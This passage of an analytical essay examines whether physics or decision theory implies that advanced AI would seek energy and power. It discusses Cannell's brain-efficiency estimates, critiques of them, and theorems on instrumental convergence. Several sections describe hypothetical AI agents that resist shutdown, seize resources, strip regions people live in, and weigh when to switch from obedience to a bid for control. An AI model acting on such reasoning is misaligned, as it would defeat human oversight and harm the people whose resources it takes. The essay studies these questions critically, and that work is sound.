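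Cannell, who builds neural networks and runs a market for renting computer chips, thinks there is little room to improve on the brain's energy efficiency. He set out the calculation in *Brain Efficiency* (2022).

Cannell argues that a bit held at the bare Landauer energy would be wrong half the time, and that a reliable one needs about an electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules), more than fifty times as much. Wires fill most of the volume of both brains and chips. He treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and assumes that a bit uses about an electronvolt at every tile. This gives roughly 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), or about 10 at a lower voltage with elaborate error correction. Both figures are close to what engineers measure in real chips. The same rule gives between 0.1 and 1 watt for the brain's wiring.

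Synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another, add about the same amount again. Cannell thinks the more precise synapses do something like 8-bit multiplication, and that each multiplication needs around 100,000 charge carriers. He estimates that the brain uses 10 watts in total, which would put it within about a factor of ten of the practical limit for a machine of its size.

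Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, while chips switch around a billion times. Cannell argues that using this extra speed to outperform the brain would take proportionally more power. A machine with the brain's design and efficiency would use 10 watts at 1,000 cycles a second, 10 kilowatts at a million and 10 megawatts at a billion. Current hardware also has too little memory. Cannell estimates that a single 2021 graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI, had enough processing power to run a brain-sized network at a brain's pace but less than a thousandth of the memory needed. About 1,000 GPUs together could hold the network and run about 1,000 copies of it at once, using roughly a kilowatt for each copy.

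If all this is right, the hardware and electricity an AI needs grow roughly in proportion to its intelligence. An AI that had just reached human level could not rewrite its own code overnight and become a million times more capable on the same machines. It would have to obtain more machines, and people might notice. The optimisation argument would then depend on the energy argument's E3, because a very large lead in skill would require a very large lead in energy.

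### Bigger machines and disputed wires

In a comment on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, a reader called habryka argued that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. Human brains use less than one per cent of the energy that people direct, so plenty is left to divert to a larger one. A one-gigawatt power station could run a million of Cannell's one-kilowatt minds. Another reader made a comparison with flight, where a bird may use fewer calories per mile than a jet, but the jet is faster and carries passengers.

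The running costs are also small. Cannell estimated that electricity and cooling for a one-kilowatt agent would cost $2,000 a year, and that renting the hardware with power included would cost between $5,000 and $20,000 a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied that $2,000 a year is trivial for such an agent, and that energy made up less than a tenth of the cost of computing. He argued that it wouldn't matter if an AI used 10,000 times as much energy per computation as John von Neumann's brain, provided it was smarter than von Neumann in every way and thought a thousand times faster.

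Others objected that the brain is efficient under constraints that engineers don't share. It had to be made of cells, run on scarce food and fit through the birth canal. If even one of those constraints severely limited brains and didn't apply to a data centre, Cannell's comparison would be weak evidence about how capable a machine could become.

These replies all accept his physics for the sake of argument, but *The Brain Is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, posted on 24 April 2023, disputes it. It accepts that a reliable bit may need more energy to store, but denies that a computer must turn all that energy into heat when it erases the bit. It also points out that moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since moving erases nothing.

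The dispute came to centre on the wires. Steven Byrnes gave the example of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long, with the voltage at one end raised over a tenth of a nanosecond. Signals cross such a short wire almost instantly, so the voltage rises along its whole length together. Landauer's argument applies only when separate states merge into fewer, and the parts of the wire were never in separate states. Byrnes therefore thinks there is nothing to erase in Cannell's tiles.

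A commenter called spxtr checked Cannell's proposed floor of 10 femtojoules per bit per millimetre against a real cable, a rigid coaxial one 100 metres long carrying a 5-gigahertz signal. With one watt going in, 94 milliwatts came out at the far end and the other 906 became heat. A standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel gave 160 billion bits a second, so the cable used less than 0.1 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, under a hundredth of Cannell's floor. Cannell answered that the tiles in his model should be longer than a nanometre for a thick metal wire, because electrons in it travel further between collisions. He said that with this correction his model gave the right answer for the cable, but Byrnes did not accept that.

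Epoch AI's *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, which models how far the standard kind of chip could improve, separately estimates the energy needed to charge a wire by multiplying its capacitance by the square of its voltage. The ranges it assumes give between 0.2 and 72 femtojoules per millimetre. Cannell's floor of 10 is well inside that range, so it could be roughly right for the chips people will build, but it doesn't look like a law of physics.

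Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, organised a prize for checking the physics, and Cannell put up part of the money. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), Gietelink Oldenziel wrote that he had become much more sceptical and that the tile model seemed likely to be invalid. He called himself a layman, so his verdict is weaker evidence than the cable. Byrnes, one of the three winners, wrote in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023) that he didn't think the argument directly mattered for the risk from AI.

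### What Cannell gave up and what he kept

Cannell conceded that he should have written "limits for conventional computation", since reversible or quantum computers could eventually do much better than the brain. He agreed that energy was not an especially tight constraint on early human-level AI and that builders could partly overcome inefficiency by brute force. He also denied ever claiming that AI could not greatly surpass people. His section on heat used a formula for objects that cool only by radiating. After critics pointed out that blood and fans carry heat away by contact, he said that part was not central.

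He kept the claim that the brain is near the limit for conventional computers, and still held that energy would tightly constrain a superintelligence. In his view, anything able to clearly overpower humanity must have more intelligence than humanity, and that takes energy. He wrote in a comment under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023) that if people diverted all the world's power, which he put at under 5 terawatts, to AIs using 20 kilowatts each, they could run only 250 million of them. Five terawatts is a reasonable ceiling for the world's electricity, but not for its total energy. On his figure of 20 kilowatts each, eight billion human-level AIs would need 160 terawatts, about eight times all the energy people now use. He added that the supply of GPUs was a much tighter limit at the time.

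That total matters only if an AI has to match the brainpower of all humanity before it can win. But at any given moment, most of the eight billion people would be asleep, at school or doing other work, and few would be working on the contest. A quarter of a billion tireless experts acting together would be a formidable opponent for any government. What remains of Cannell's case is mostly an argument against an AI becoming vastly more capable within hours on the machines it already has. It is a much weaker argument against a slower rise, which Cannell himself expects. He thinks that if AI does cause human extinction, it will probably be by gradually outcompeting people economically.

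### An estimate larger than civilisation's supply

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, go much further. They argue that a superintelligence built from present-day chips would need more power than civilisation has, and they offer an equation for the amount:

E = E(brain) × *f* × *G* × *s*

E(brain) is the brain's power, which the paper puts at 12 watts. The factor *f* is how much less efficient computers are than brains, *G* is the number of people the AI must match, and *s* is how far it must surpass them. The paper sets *G* at 8 billion, because people think in groups, and *s* at 3, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

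Nearly everything depends on *f*. They take it from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in fine biological detail. Its supercomputer used 270 kilowatts to simulate 10 million neurons and needed more than eight hours for one second of brain activity. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so Stiefel and Coggan scale the power up to 2.7 gigawatts. They then state that brains are 9 × 10⁸ times as efficient. (Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts actually gives 2.25 × 10⁸, but a factor of four hardly matters here.) Because the simulation ran about 30,000 times slower than life, they multiply by that as well and arrive at *f* = 2.7 × 10¹³. The equation then gives

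12 × 2.7 × 10¹³ × 8 × 10⁹ × 3 ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts

This is about 2 per cent of the sun's total output. Even an AI that had to surpass only one person would need 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, nearly fifty times humanity's energy use.

However, *f* measures the energy needed to imitate a brain's cells, which is different from the energy needed to do what a brain does. Simulating a pocket calculator atom by atom would also take a supercomputer, though arithmetic doesn't require one. Stiefel and Coggan assume that a machine can equal human intelligence only if it carries out computations of the same complexity in the same time. They argue that the machine's design doesn't matter because an ox and a car must do the same work to pull a cart a given distance. That is true, but the car does this work without simulating the ox's muscles, and a machine might likewise match human intelligence without simulating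 a brain's cells.

They concede that a machine that skipped the biological detail might use 1,000 times less energy. That lowers their estimate for surpassing one person to just under one terawatt, slightly less than the 1.2 terawatts of generating capacity they give for the United States. This concession alone contradicts their claim that any reasonable assumptions put the energy use orders of magnitude above that of a large industrial nation.

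Measurements of working AI systems are stronger evidence against Stiefel and Coggan's estimate. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules, about what a 20-watt brain uses in 43 seconds. Stiefel and Coggan estimate that a single second of human thought on a computer would take 7.7 × 10¹³ joules, nearly a hundred billion times as much as the Gemini prompt. An AI that works on a problem for hours uses far more energy than a typical short exchange, but no plausible amount of extra work would make up that difference.

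The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of 47 gigawatts. AI was only part of their work, yet AI systems were already answering questions and writing software for a very large number of people. If *f* were 2.7 × 10¹³, all the data centres together could have done only about one seven-thousandth of one person's thinking.

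Stiefel and Coggan would say that none of this counts, since they exclude written text and other success in limited fields as evidence of human-level intelligence. But that exclusion means no test of current AI could show their value of *f* to be wrong, and a contest for control of the world will depend on what the machines can do, not on whether they do it as a brain would.

The largest AI data centre in operation is Colossus 2, which Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking puts at about 946 megawatts. That is roughly 0.005 per cent of the power humanity directs. Estimates differ on how many human-level minds it could run if such minds existed and all its power went to them.

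| Source of the estimate | Power per mind | Minds on 946 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain | 20 watts | 47 million |
| *Brain Efficiency* | 1 kilowatt | 946,000 |
| Cannell's 2023 comment | 20 kilowatts | 47,000 |
| Stiefel and Coggan | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ watts | 0.000003 |

By either of Cannell's figures, one site would match a large research workforce while using a tiny fraction of the world's energy. The figures would also change as software improved, since a better algorithm can get the same result from fewer operations. They don't measure how well the minds at such a site would plan, and a million mediocre planners may never find a plan that one good planner would.

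### Cognitive work

If a data centre can hold that much thinking, it might be dangerous in something like the way a power station is. Daniel Murfet's *Cognitive Work and AI Safety* (2024) develops this comparison. Murfet defines cognitive work as directed change in the world's information content that would be unlikely to happen by chance, a concept close to Yudkowsky's optimisation power. Data centres and AI models supply cognitive work when they answer questions or help with decisions, just as power stations and machines supply physical work.

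Murfet sees a pattern in the history of technology. People discover a powerful phenomenon, but exploiting it takes extreme conditions that can hurt them, so they need controls in proportion to the danger. A nuclear reactor, for example, runs at temperatures and pressures no human could survive, so engineers enclose it in a vessel. With AI, the extreme condition is the density of computing. Murfet compares a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, to a boulder on a hillside, which is only atoms but is dangerous because of where it sits. The weights are only bits on a disk, but they are in an arrangement that would almost never arise by chance, and using them releases the effort that went into arranging them.

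He worries that people may become unable to keep up with events. He suggests that human minds can handle only a limited range of speed and complexity in the things they have to predict, much as human bodies tolerate only a limited range of temperatures. Many thinking machines could push the world outside that range. He cites research on financial markets, where ultrafast trading programs produced new kinds of behaviour too fast for people to follow. He also thinks the change could come abruptly, as when water turns to steam.

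Many AI systems that each make sensible local decisions could together settle into a pattern that leaves people with little control. No AI has to want anything for this to happen, just as water molecules form a whirlpool without intending to. This differs from dominance because no agent is getting its way. People might therefore lose control even if AI systems never competed with them.

The first commenter to reply called the analogy between physical and cognitive work superficial. Physical work is a useful idea because it obeys the laws of thermodynamics, and the commenter asked what equivalent laws cognitive work obeys. Copying an algorithm seems to double the supply of cognitive work with almost no effort, and a password can give access to a great deal of optimisation at once. Training a model on random labels takes as much effort as training it on real ones, but produces a useless model.

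Murfet answered that the laws are those of information theory. If someone has no idea which of four answers to a chemistry question is right, and a model's reply rules out two of them, the reply has done one bit of work. He compared the model trained on random labels to a power station made of dark matter, because it may contain a great deal but nothing connects it to anything a person wants to know.

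This reply deals with the random labels better than with the copying. Information theory does limit how much an answer can reveal, and the Touchette–Lloyd bound limits what an agent can then do with it. But energy is conserved, so whatever comes out of a power station must have gone in, and nothing similar holds for what a trained model can do. Cannell estimates that the weights of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, hold about 10¹² bits. A copy of them can do as much as the original, and writing it onto a blank disk erases nothing, so the Landauer limit sets no minimum energy for the copying. Even if someone had to clear that many bits from a used disk first, the limit would be only about three billionths of a joule.

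Murfet conceded that the perspective has limits and could turn into empty slogans if used carelessly. When a reader asked how to measure cognitive work, he said he had nothing coherent to offer yet. He suggested following thermodynamics, where physicists can infer the work done from the change in a system's internal energy and the heat that has flowed, without knowing how the work was done. Nobody has yet identified the equivalent quantities for an AI.

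## Why an agent that maximises expected utility would want energy

The usual argument that an agent would want energy rests on expected utility, since physics only limits what the agent can do with energy. Omohundro (2008) used a chess-playing robot as his example. He argued that unless its designers took special precautions, the robot would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety.

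Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, illustrated the reasoning with a chess-playing robot whose utility function counts the games it wins against good players. More computing power would help it play better, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it can expect more wins with more of either. If someone unplugs it, it wins no more games. Burglary and murder have no negative weight in its utility function, so they matter to the robot only if they affect how many games it wins.

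Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) lists the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and argues that having more of them helps with almost any goal. In 2012 Nick Bostrom stated the general idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue certain things because those things would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom included resources because an agent with mature technology could use matter and free energy for nearly any purpose, including more thinking and stronger defences. He also expected that an agent able to build self-copying space probes could collect resources beyond Earth with very little effort, so even a small benefit would justify collecting them.

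Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", meaning that an agent will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them. One is a drive towards efficiency. A better search algorithm takes the chess robot some effort once and helps in every later game. If it halves the energy needed for each move, a 10-kilowatt supply can power as many moves as 20 kilowatts did before. An agent that maximises expected utility has no general reason to prefer new power stations to better software, so the robot should put its next hour of effort into whichever adds more wins. If Cannell is right that ordinary hardware has little efficiency left to gain, enlarging the supply would fairly soon become the better use of its effort.

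Omohundro also argued that an AI would maximise expected utility. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles, burning fuel without ever getting anywhere better. Rivals can make money from such inconsistencies, and a system able to rewrite itself would have an incentive to remove them. This shows that some inconsistent agents waste resources, but it does not show that every advanced AI will be consistent. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes expected-utility maximisation in his proofs but is sceptical of arguments that optimisation must produce it.

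### Regions the agent does not care about

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turned Omohundro's argument into theorems. Their model divides the universe into regions. At each step the agent distributes its resources among the regions, and the resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there. Its actions may use up resources or produce more. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the final state of each region.

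Suppose people live in one of the regions and the agent is indifferent to that region, meaning it values all of the region's possible states equally. Whether the agent leaves the people alone depends on whether it can find what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", a plan that returns all the resources it uses and produces extra. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually generate more energy than it took to make them.

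If the agent can get a cheap lunch from the people's region using only resources it would otherwise leave idle, then at least one of its optimal plans takes resources from that region. This result is weak because another optimal plan might leave the region alone. A second theorem shows that if the extra resources also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan takes them.

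The third theorem covers an agent that does care about the region to some extent. Let Δ be the difference in value between the region's best and worst states. Let *u* be the most the agent can achieve elsewhere without the region's resources, and *U* what it can achieve elsewhere with them. Every optimal plan takes resources from the region if

*U* > *u* + Δ

For example, suppose the agent can achieve a utility of 100 elsewhere without the region's resources and 130 with them. If Δ is 20, it will take the resources even if that leaves the region in its worst possible state. If Δ is 40, the theorem does not guarantee that it will take them.

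Benson-Tilsen and Soares also describe a toy world in which an agent gets energy by destroying order. Each region is a row of cells, and each cell holds a 0, a 1 or an X. Burning a 0 or a 1 gives the agent one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. The agent can spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, but gives them more weight in some regions than in others. Where 1s have no weight, it burns every cell, or all but one, as long as the other regions started with enough 0s to spend the energy on. Where 1s have weight, it leaves at most one 0 and turns the rest into 1s or burns them. A resident who liked the old arrangement would lose it in either kind of region.

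Suppose only three cells remain: a 1 in a region with weight 1, a 0 in a region with weight 2 and a 0 in a region with weight 3. If the agent burns the 1 to set the weight-3 cell to 1, its score is 3. If it burns the weight-2 cell instead, it keeps the original 1 and scores 4. So it burns the weight-2 cell, even though it values that region more than the weight-1 region, because a 0 adds nothing to its score.

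Some critics, including the physicist Frank Tipler, have argued that the universe holds so many resources that powerful agents would leave people alone. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, even when resources are abundant elsewhere, the agent spares Earth only if stripping it would take more resources than it yields, which they find implausible. They estimate that a square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and that the living matter on it holds about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy. Burning the plants and animals would yield only as much energy as about ten days of sunlight, so a patient agent would value the land more than the life on it.

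Other critics expect an agent to gain more from trade than from force. In the model, an agent trades for as long as trade brings in more resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it reasonable to assume that trade will bring in more only while the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. But the agent is the only decision-maker in their model. People are part of a region whose behaviour the agent can predict, and the modeller has to specify what the agent would lose by fighting them. So the theorems show what an agent would do if it could take resources while using up few of its own, but they cannot show whether a real agent would be in that position.

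### Three end states against one

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, leave the agent's goal open and ask which actions would be best for most of the goals it might have. They use Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward that depends on its current state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time.

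Suppose an agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, it reaches end state A and stays there for ever. If it goes right, it reaches a junction where it can choose any one of three end states, B, C or D. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goal might model that goal by drawing a value for each end state independently and uniformly from 0 to 1.

Going right is best whenever B, C or D has the highest of the four values. Each end state is equally likely to have the highest value, so going right is best for 3/4 of goals. The expected maximum of *n* uniform draws is *n*/(*n* + 1), so the agent can also attain a higher value on average by going right (3/4) than by going left (1/2).

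The two results match at 3/4 because the values are uniform. The chance that A's value is below any number *x* between 0 and 1 is *x*, so the chance that A loses to the best of the other three equals the average value of that best one. A different distribution would change the average, but going right would still be best for 3/4 of goals.

The proof also works without averages. A goal that values A at 0.9, B at 0.5, C at 0.3 and D at 0.1 favours going left. Swapping A's value with B's, C's or D's produces a goal that favours going right, so every goal that favours left has three counterparts that favour right. Turner and colleagues prove results of this kind for much more complex environments, in which the paths available in one direction include a relabelled copy of those available in the other. They point out that many environments in which people can shut an agent down have this symmetry,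 because shutdown leaves the agent in one state for good, while staying on keeps many states within reach.

They measure how well placed an agent is by a quantity called POWER:

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of [V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here V\* is the most reward the agent could collect starting from state *s*, and R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, which the agent can no longer affect. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. The factor at the front turns a total into an average per step. In the small case, the junction has a POWER of 3/4 and A has a POWER of 1/2 for any γ.

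POWER depends on whether an agent can stay in the states it reaches, as well as on how many it can reach. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent can stay where it is or visit a neighbouring state, but it must come straight back after each visit. If later rewards count almost as much as earlier ones, its POWER is about 0.58, compared with 0.67 for an agent that could settle in either of two states and 0.5 for one stuck in a dead end.

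The results depend on averaging over goals without favouring some over others. If the average covers only goals that reward being shut down, shutdown has the highest POWER. Nobody builds an AI by drawing its goals at random, so a result that holds for most goals need not hold for most of the AI systems people will build. The theorem is more useful as a warning about what to expect if developers have little control over their systems' goals.

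### From options to joules

The small case doesn't involve energy, and its end states could be destinations or dishes on a menu. An agent can gain options without gaining energy, and the reverse is also possible. A prisoner whose cell gets a bigger electricity supply has more energy but can't open any more doors, while a key would open the doors without supplying any energy.

Going from "more options" to "more joules" requires a further premise, that extra energy gives an agent more useful options without removing any. The inequality behind E2, from *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, covers the ideal case, because extra options with no downside never lower the best attainable value. Suppose V(*E*) is the value of an agent's best plan when it directs *E* watts. If the agent can leave any surplus unused and the surplus has no downside, V(*E*) can't fall as *E* rises.

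But V(*E*) may stay flat. An AI that needs 10 megawatts for a week to prove a theorem gains nothing from an eleventh megawatt that its software can't use. Real acquisition also has costs. So an agent that maximises expected utility should acquire an extra Δ*E* watts only if

V(*E* + Δ*E*) − V(*E*) > cost of acquiring Δ*E*

with the cost measured in the same units as utility.

Even a moderate penalty can remove the tendency in the small case. If going right reduces the agent's utility by *c*, then right is best for a share 3/4 − *c* + *c*⁴/4 of goals. A penalty of 0.1 reduces the share to 65 per cent, and a penalty of 0.25 reduces it to almost exactly 50 per cent. If the agent instead faces a one-in-three risk that someone will stop it on the way and leave it with nothing, the share again falls to a half. How well people guard power stations therefore greatly affects whether an AI's goals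 favour seizing one.

### Tarsney's theorems and near-absolute power

Tarsney wanted a version of the argument that assumes less about both goals and environments. His agent faces a finite tree of choices and chance events. He draws its utility function at random, with every outcome equally likely to be the favourite and no pattern of preferences excluded except indifference between all outcomes. Each position in the tree gives the agent a set of lotteries to choose from, each assigning a probability to every outcome. A more powerful position offers a larger set of lotteries, but "larger" can mean several things.

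If one position offers every lottery that another does, and some extra ones, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. The choice isn't certain, because the extra lotteries may not help with the agent's particular goal. But if the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, some extra lottery will be better for almost any goal, and the agent will choose the more powerful position with probability 1. Tarsney suggests that money, energy or computing power might enlarge an agent's options in this way, by raising its chance of success at whatever it attempts. This is the closest the theory comes to proving that agents want energy, but it assumes that energy has this effect. Tarsney says the assumption involves quite a bit of idealisation.

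Most real positions, like owning a boat and owning a car, can't be ranked in this way. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents would choose. His proof compares two positions, shown below with four possible outcomes.

| | Rule out any one outcome, leaving the rest equally likely | Raise any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest |
|---|---|---|
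| Agent that likes three outcomes equally and hates one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Agent that likes only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The figures are the expected utilities of the agent's best choice. The easily pleased agent wants the power to veto, and the hard-to-please agent wants the power to promote. A real AI choosing between owning a power station and advising its regulator could face the same kind of trade-off.

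Near-absolute power doesn't have this problem. An agent with absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, would score 1 in both rows of the table. Expected utility changes smoothly with the probabilities, so an agent that could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would score almost as well. An agent with almost any goal therefore has some reason to want near-absolute power, although getting it may require giving up too much.

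For this reason, Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts most about agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may predict little about AI systems in a world of many rivals, where even the strongest has no realistic hope of such power and seeking it would be dangerous.

The comparison can be made exact. Let *q* be the expected utility of carrying on quietly, *w* the utility of a successful bid for near-absolute power and *l* the utility of a failed one. The bid is worth making if its chance of success, *p*, satisfies

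*p* > (*q* − *l*)/(*w* − *l*)

Suppose winning a contest has a utility of 0.95 and losing it has a utility of 0.05. An agent that expects 0.5 from staying out should compete only if its chance of winning is above 50%. That threshold rises to 90% if the agent expects 0.86 from staying out, and falls to 10% if it expects 0.14.

This inequality links an agent's chance of winning to its reason for competing. An agent that serves its goal best by obeying while it is weak may serve the same goal better by bidding for control once it is stronger. The inequality also implies that people can make a bid less attractive by reducing its chance of success or by improving the quiet alternative, as judged by the agent's own standards.

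An agent can want power without wanting to take it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want the same toppings, and who are so deferential that any one could get something different just by asking. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Their power would conflict only if they wanted different things and wouldn't give way. Tarsney leaves open how often an agent that seeks power would need to disempower others, and the argument from power-seeking to dominance depends on the answer.

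### Agents with more than one goal

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that these results fall well short of showing that AI would disempower humanity. An agent may not pursue power even if power would help it reach many goals, and an agent that does pursue some power may stop short of causing a catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people want to rule the world, and he thinks this is partly because most of them find the idea unappealing. He concludes that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems he examines show that AI would seek power to the extreme degree that the case for catastrophe requires.

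Benson-Tilsen and Soares's inequality helps to clarify this disagreement. In its terms, Thorstad's scruples are a large Δ, which the money from a bank isn't enough to outweigh. The theorem applies only to agents whose concern for people is small compared with what they stand to gain, and it doesn't show that AI systems will be like that.

Thorstad gives some reasons to think they won't be. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to speed up its trials. Thorstad thinks this might happen if designers had to write goals as simple formulas, but language models already interpret instructions better than that. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would do this, its answer was no, with sensible moral reasons. He also gives little weight to the example of an agent that learned to collect keys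 for their own sake and ignored the chests they were meant to open. He argues that such systems are very simple, and that training on a wider range of situations should make these mistakes rarer.

The GPT-4o conversation is weak evidence, because a model's answer to a hypothetical question doesn't settle what it would do if it had the means and a task to finish. Thorstad's argument about the burden of proof is stronger. An AI could value green tea slightly too much and be misaligned without endangering anyone. The argument for expecting domination requires an AI that either gives far too little weight to human disempowerment or has some other goal that can outweigh it.

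Resources matter most in the second case, because the gain *U* − *u* increases with what is available to take. A scruple worth 40 points would prevent a theft worth 30 but not one worth 3,000. If every extra watt keeps adding utility, a large enough energy source will outweigh any finite scruple. This wouldn't hold if the value of extra energy levelled off, or if the agent treated some acts as forbidden whatever the gain.

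Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also uses decision theory, and finds that randomly chosen desires produce only a few general biases, towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires, or allow more choices later. He finds no general reason to think an agent is more likely than not to choose to acquire resources. Defenders of convergence can answer that resources are valuable mainly because they allow more choices later, so only a model that includes those later choices can test the claim. That reply is fair, but it relies on the same premise about options and joules.

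Gallow also warns that the thesis can become trivial. If "power" just means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up, nobody could deny that power is useful. Tarsney accepts that his positive results are mathematically elementary, but he points out that they imply that an agent that values the better position will run some risk to reach it. His results also give some support to the more specific claims about survival and information. An agent that survives can still choose to do nothing, and an agent that learns something without giving anything up can ignore it, so neither agent loses any lottery it would otherwise have had.

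### Easily satisfied goals and trained systems

Many goals take very little energy to achieve. Suppose an agent's utility is 1 if a litre of water has boiled by four o'clock and 0 otherwise. Boiling the water takes about a tenth of a kilowatt-hour. After that, the agent's only use for more energy is to make sure that it has succeeded, as the coin-flipping AI did when it surrounded the sun with solar collectors to power its checks.

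How many checks the agent should make depends on how much each one reduces expected utility by using resources. Suppose there is initially a 1 per cent chance that the kettle has failed unnoticed, and each check makes such a failure ten times less likely. The first check adds 0.009 to expected utility, the second 0.0009 and the third 0.00009. If the resources used have no value to the agent, it has a reason to keep checking for ever. If using them lowers expected utility by 0.001 per check, it should stop after the first. A modest goal therefore limits how much energy an agent seeks only when getting energy involves some loss, and a more capable agent may be able to get energy with less loss.

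In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon proposed agents that "satisfice", accepting any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best. A satisficer has no general reason to acquire more energy once it finds an adequate plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention the idea but aren't sure it would be safe, because a satisficer could do a job adequately by building a powerful maximiser to do it.

A trained AI may not be optimal at anything. Its designers reward certain behaviour during training, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that this does not show the finished system will try to maximise that reward. Turner and colleagues proved their theorems for optimal policies and left learned policies for later work. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), has a chapter on extending the theory to learned policies in the real world.

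Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that literal maximisation is impossible in practice. They argue that a powerful system that only approximates it would still strip a region of resources if it could work out how, but their model can't show when a particular algorithm would work this out. A better planner is more likely to notice that extra energy would serve its goal, but better planning doesn't make it more likely to have a stable goal or one that people would object to. Judging how likely those are requires looking at how people train the system and what it does.

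### Deliberate acquisition and side effects

An agent with no ill will towards people could still harm them by taking their energy and matter for its own use. It could also leave their property alone but harm them through the side effects of its work, much as a factory can harm people downstream by poisoning a river.

If an agent takes things deliberately, it comes into conflict with their owners straight away, because they lose something and may defend it. The agent has to be strong enough to overcome them or skilled enough to avoid a fight. An agent that causes harm as a side effect need not face opposition at first, since people might not notice the damage or might not agree on what to do about it. Once they try to intervene, the agent has a reason to stop them, and the harm is no longer only a side effect.

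Waste heat is the simplest example, because almost all the energy an agent uses on Earth eventually becomes heat. Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight and keeps a steady temperature by radiating the same amount into space. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, so adding heat warms the planet by

Δ*T* = *T* × [(1 + *x*)^(1/4) − 1]

where *x* is the added heat as a fraction of absorbed sunlight. *T* is the temperature at which Earth radiates, about 255 kelvin.

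Humanity's 20 terawatts equal about 0.016 per cent of the sunlight Earth absorbs and warm the planet by roughly 0.01 K. Releasing about 1,200 terawatts, some 60 times present human use, would be like adding 1 per cent to absorbed sunlight. The formula gives a warming of 255 × (1.01^(1/4) − 1), or about 0.6 K. Releasing 12,000 terawatts would add 10 per cent and warm the planet by about 6 K. These figures leave out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warmer air holds, which would probably at least double the warming. An agent that used 12,000 terawatts could therefore make large parts of Earth unliveable for people just by running its machines.

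About 1.3 million data centres the size of Colossus 2 could run on 1,200 terawatts, which is roughly sixty times the world's current energy use. Energy use would take about two centuries to grow that much at 2 per cent a year, but only about six years if machines that build other machines doubled it every year. People would then have far less time to notice the problem and agree on a response, which is one reason the speed of AI development matters.

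The calculation applies to energy that would not otherwise have warmed Earth, such as nuclear power or sunlight collected in space and beamed down. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that Earth would have absorbed anyway, but they need a lot of land. At 10⁷ joules of sunlight per square metre a day, panels with an efficiency of 20 per cent would average about 23 watts per square metre. Supplying 1,200 terawatts would take around 50 million square kilometres of panels, roughly a third of the world's land. This would replace the climate problem with a conflict over farmland, because the agent would be taking land that people use.

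The agent might be able to prevent a side effect with little loss of output. It could put its hottest machinery in space, where, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares note, computers may be easier to cool. If this reduced its expected output by 1 per cent, an agent with even a modest concern for people would probably accept the loss, but a completely indifferent agent would have no reason to give up anything unless people could force it to.

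### What the motive recommends at different stages

Maximising expected utility can give an agent a reason to want more energy, but how it should get that energy depends on the available sources and its chances of securing them. For a newly built AI, existing power stations are by far the most useful source. Its chance of taking them by force is small, so maximising expected utility would normally mean earning money and buying the electricity.

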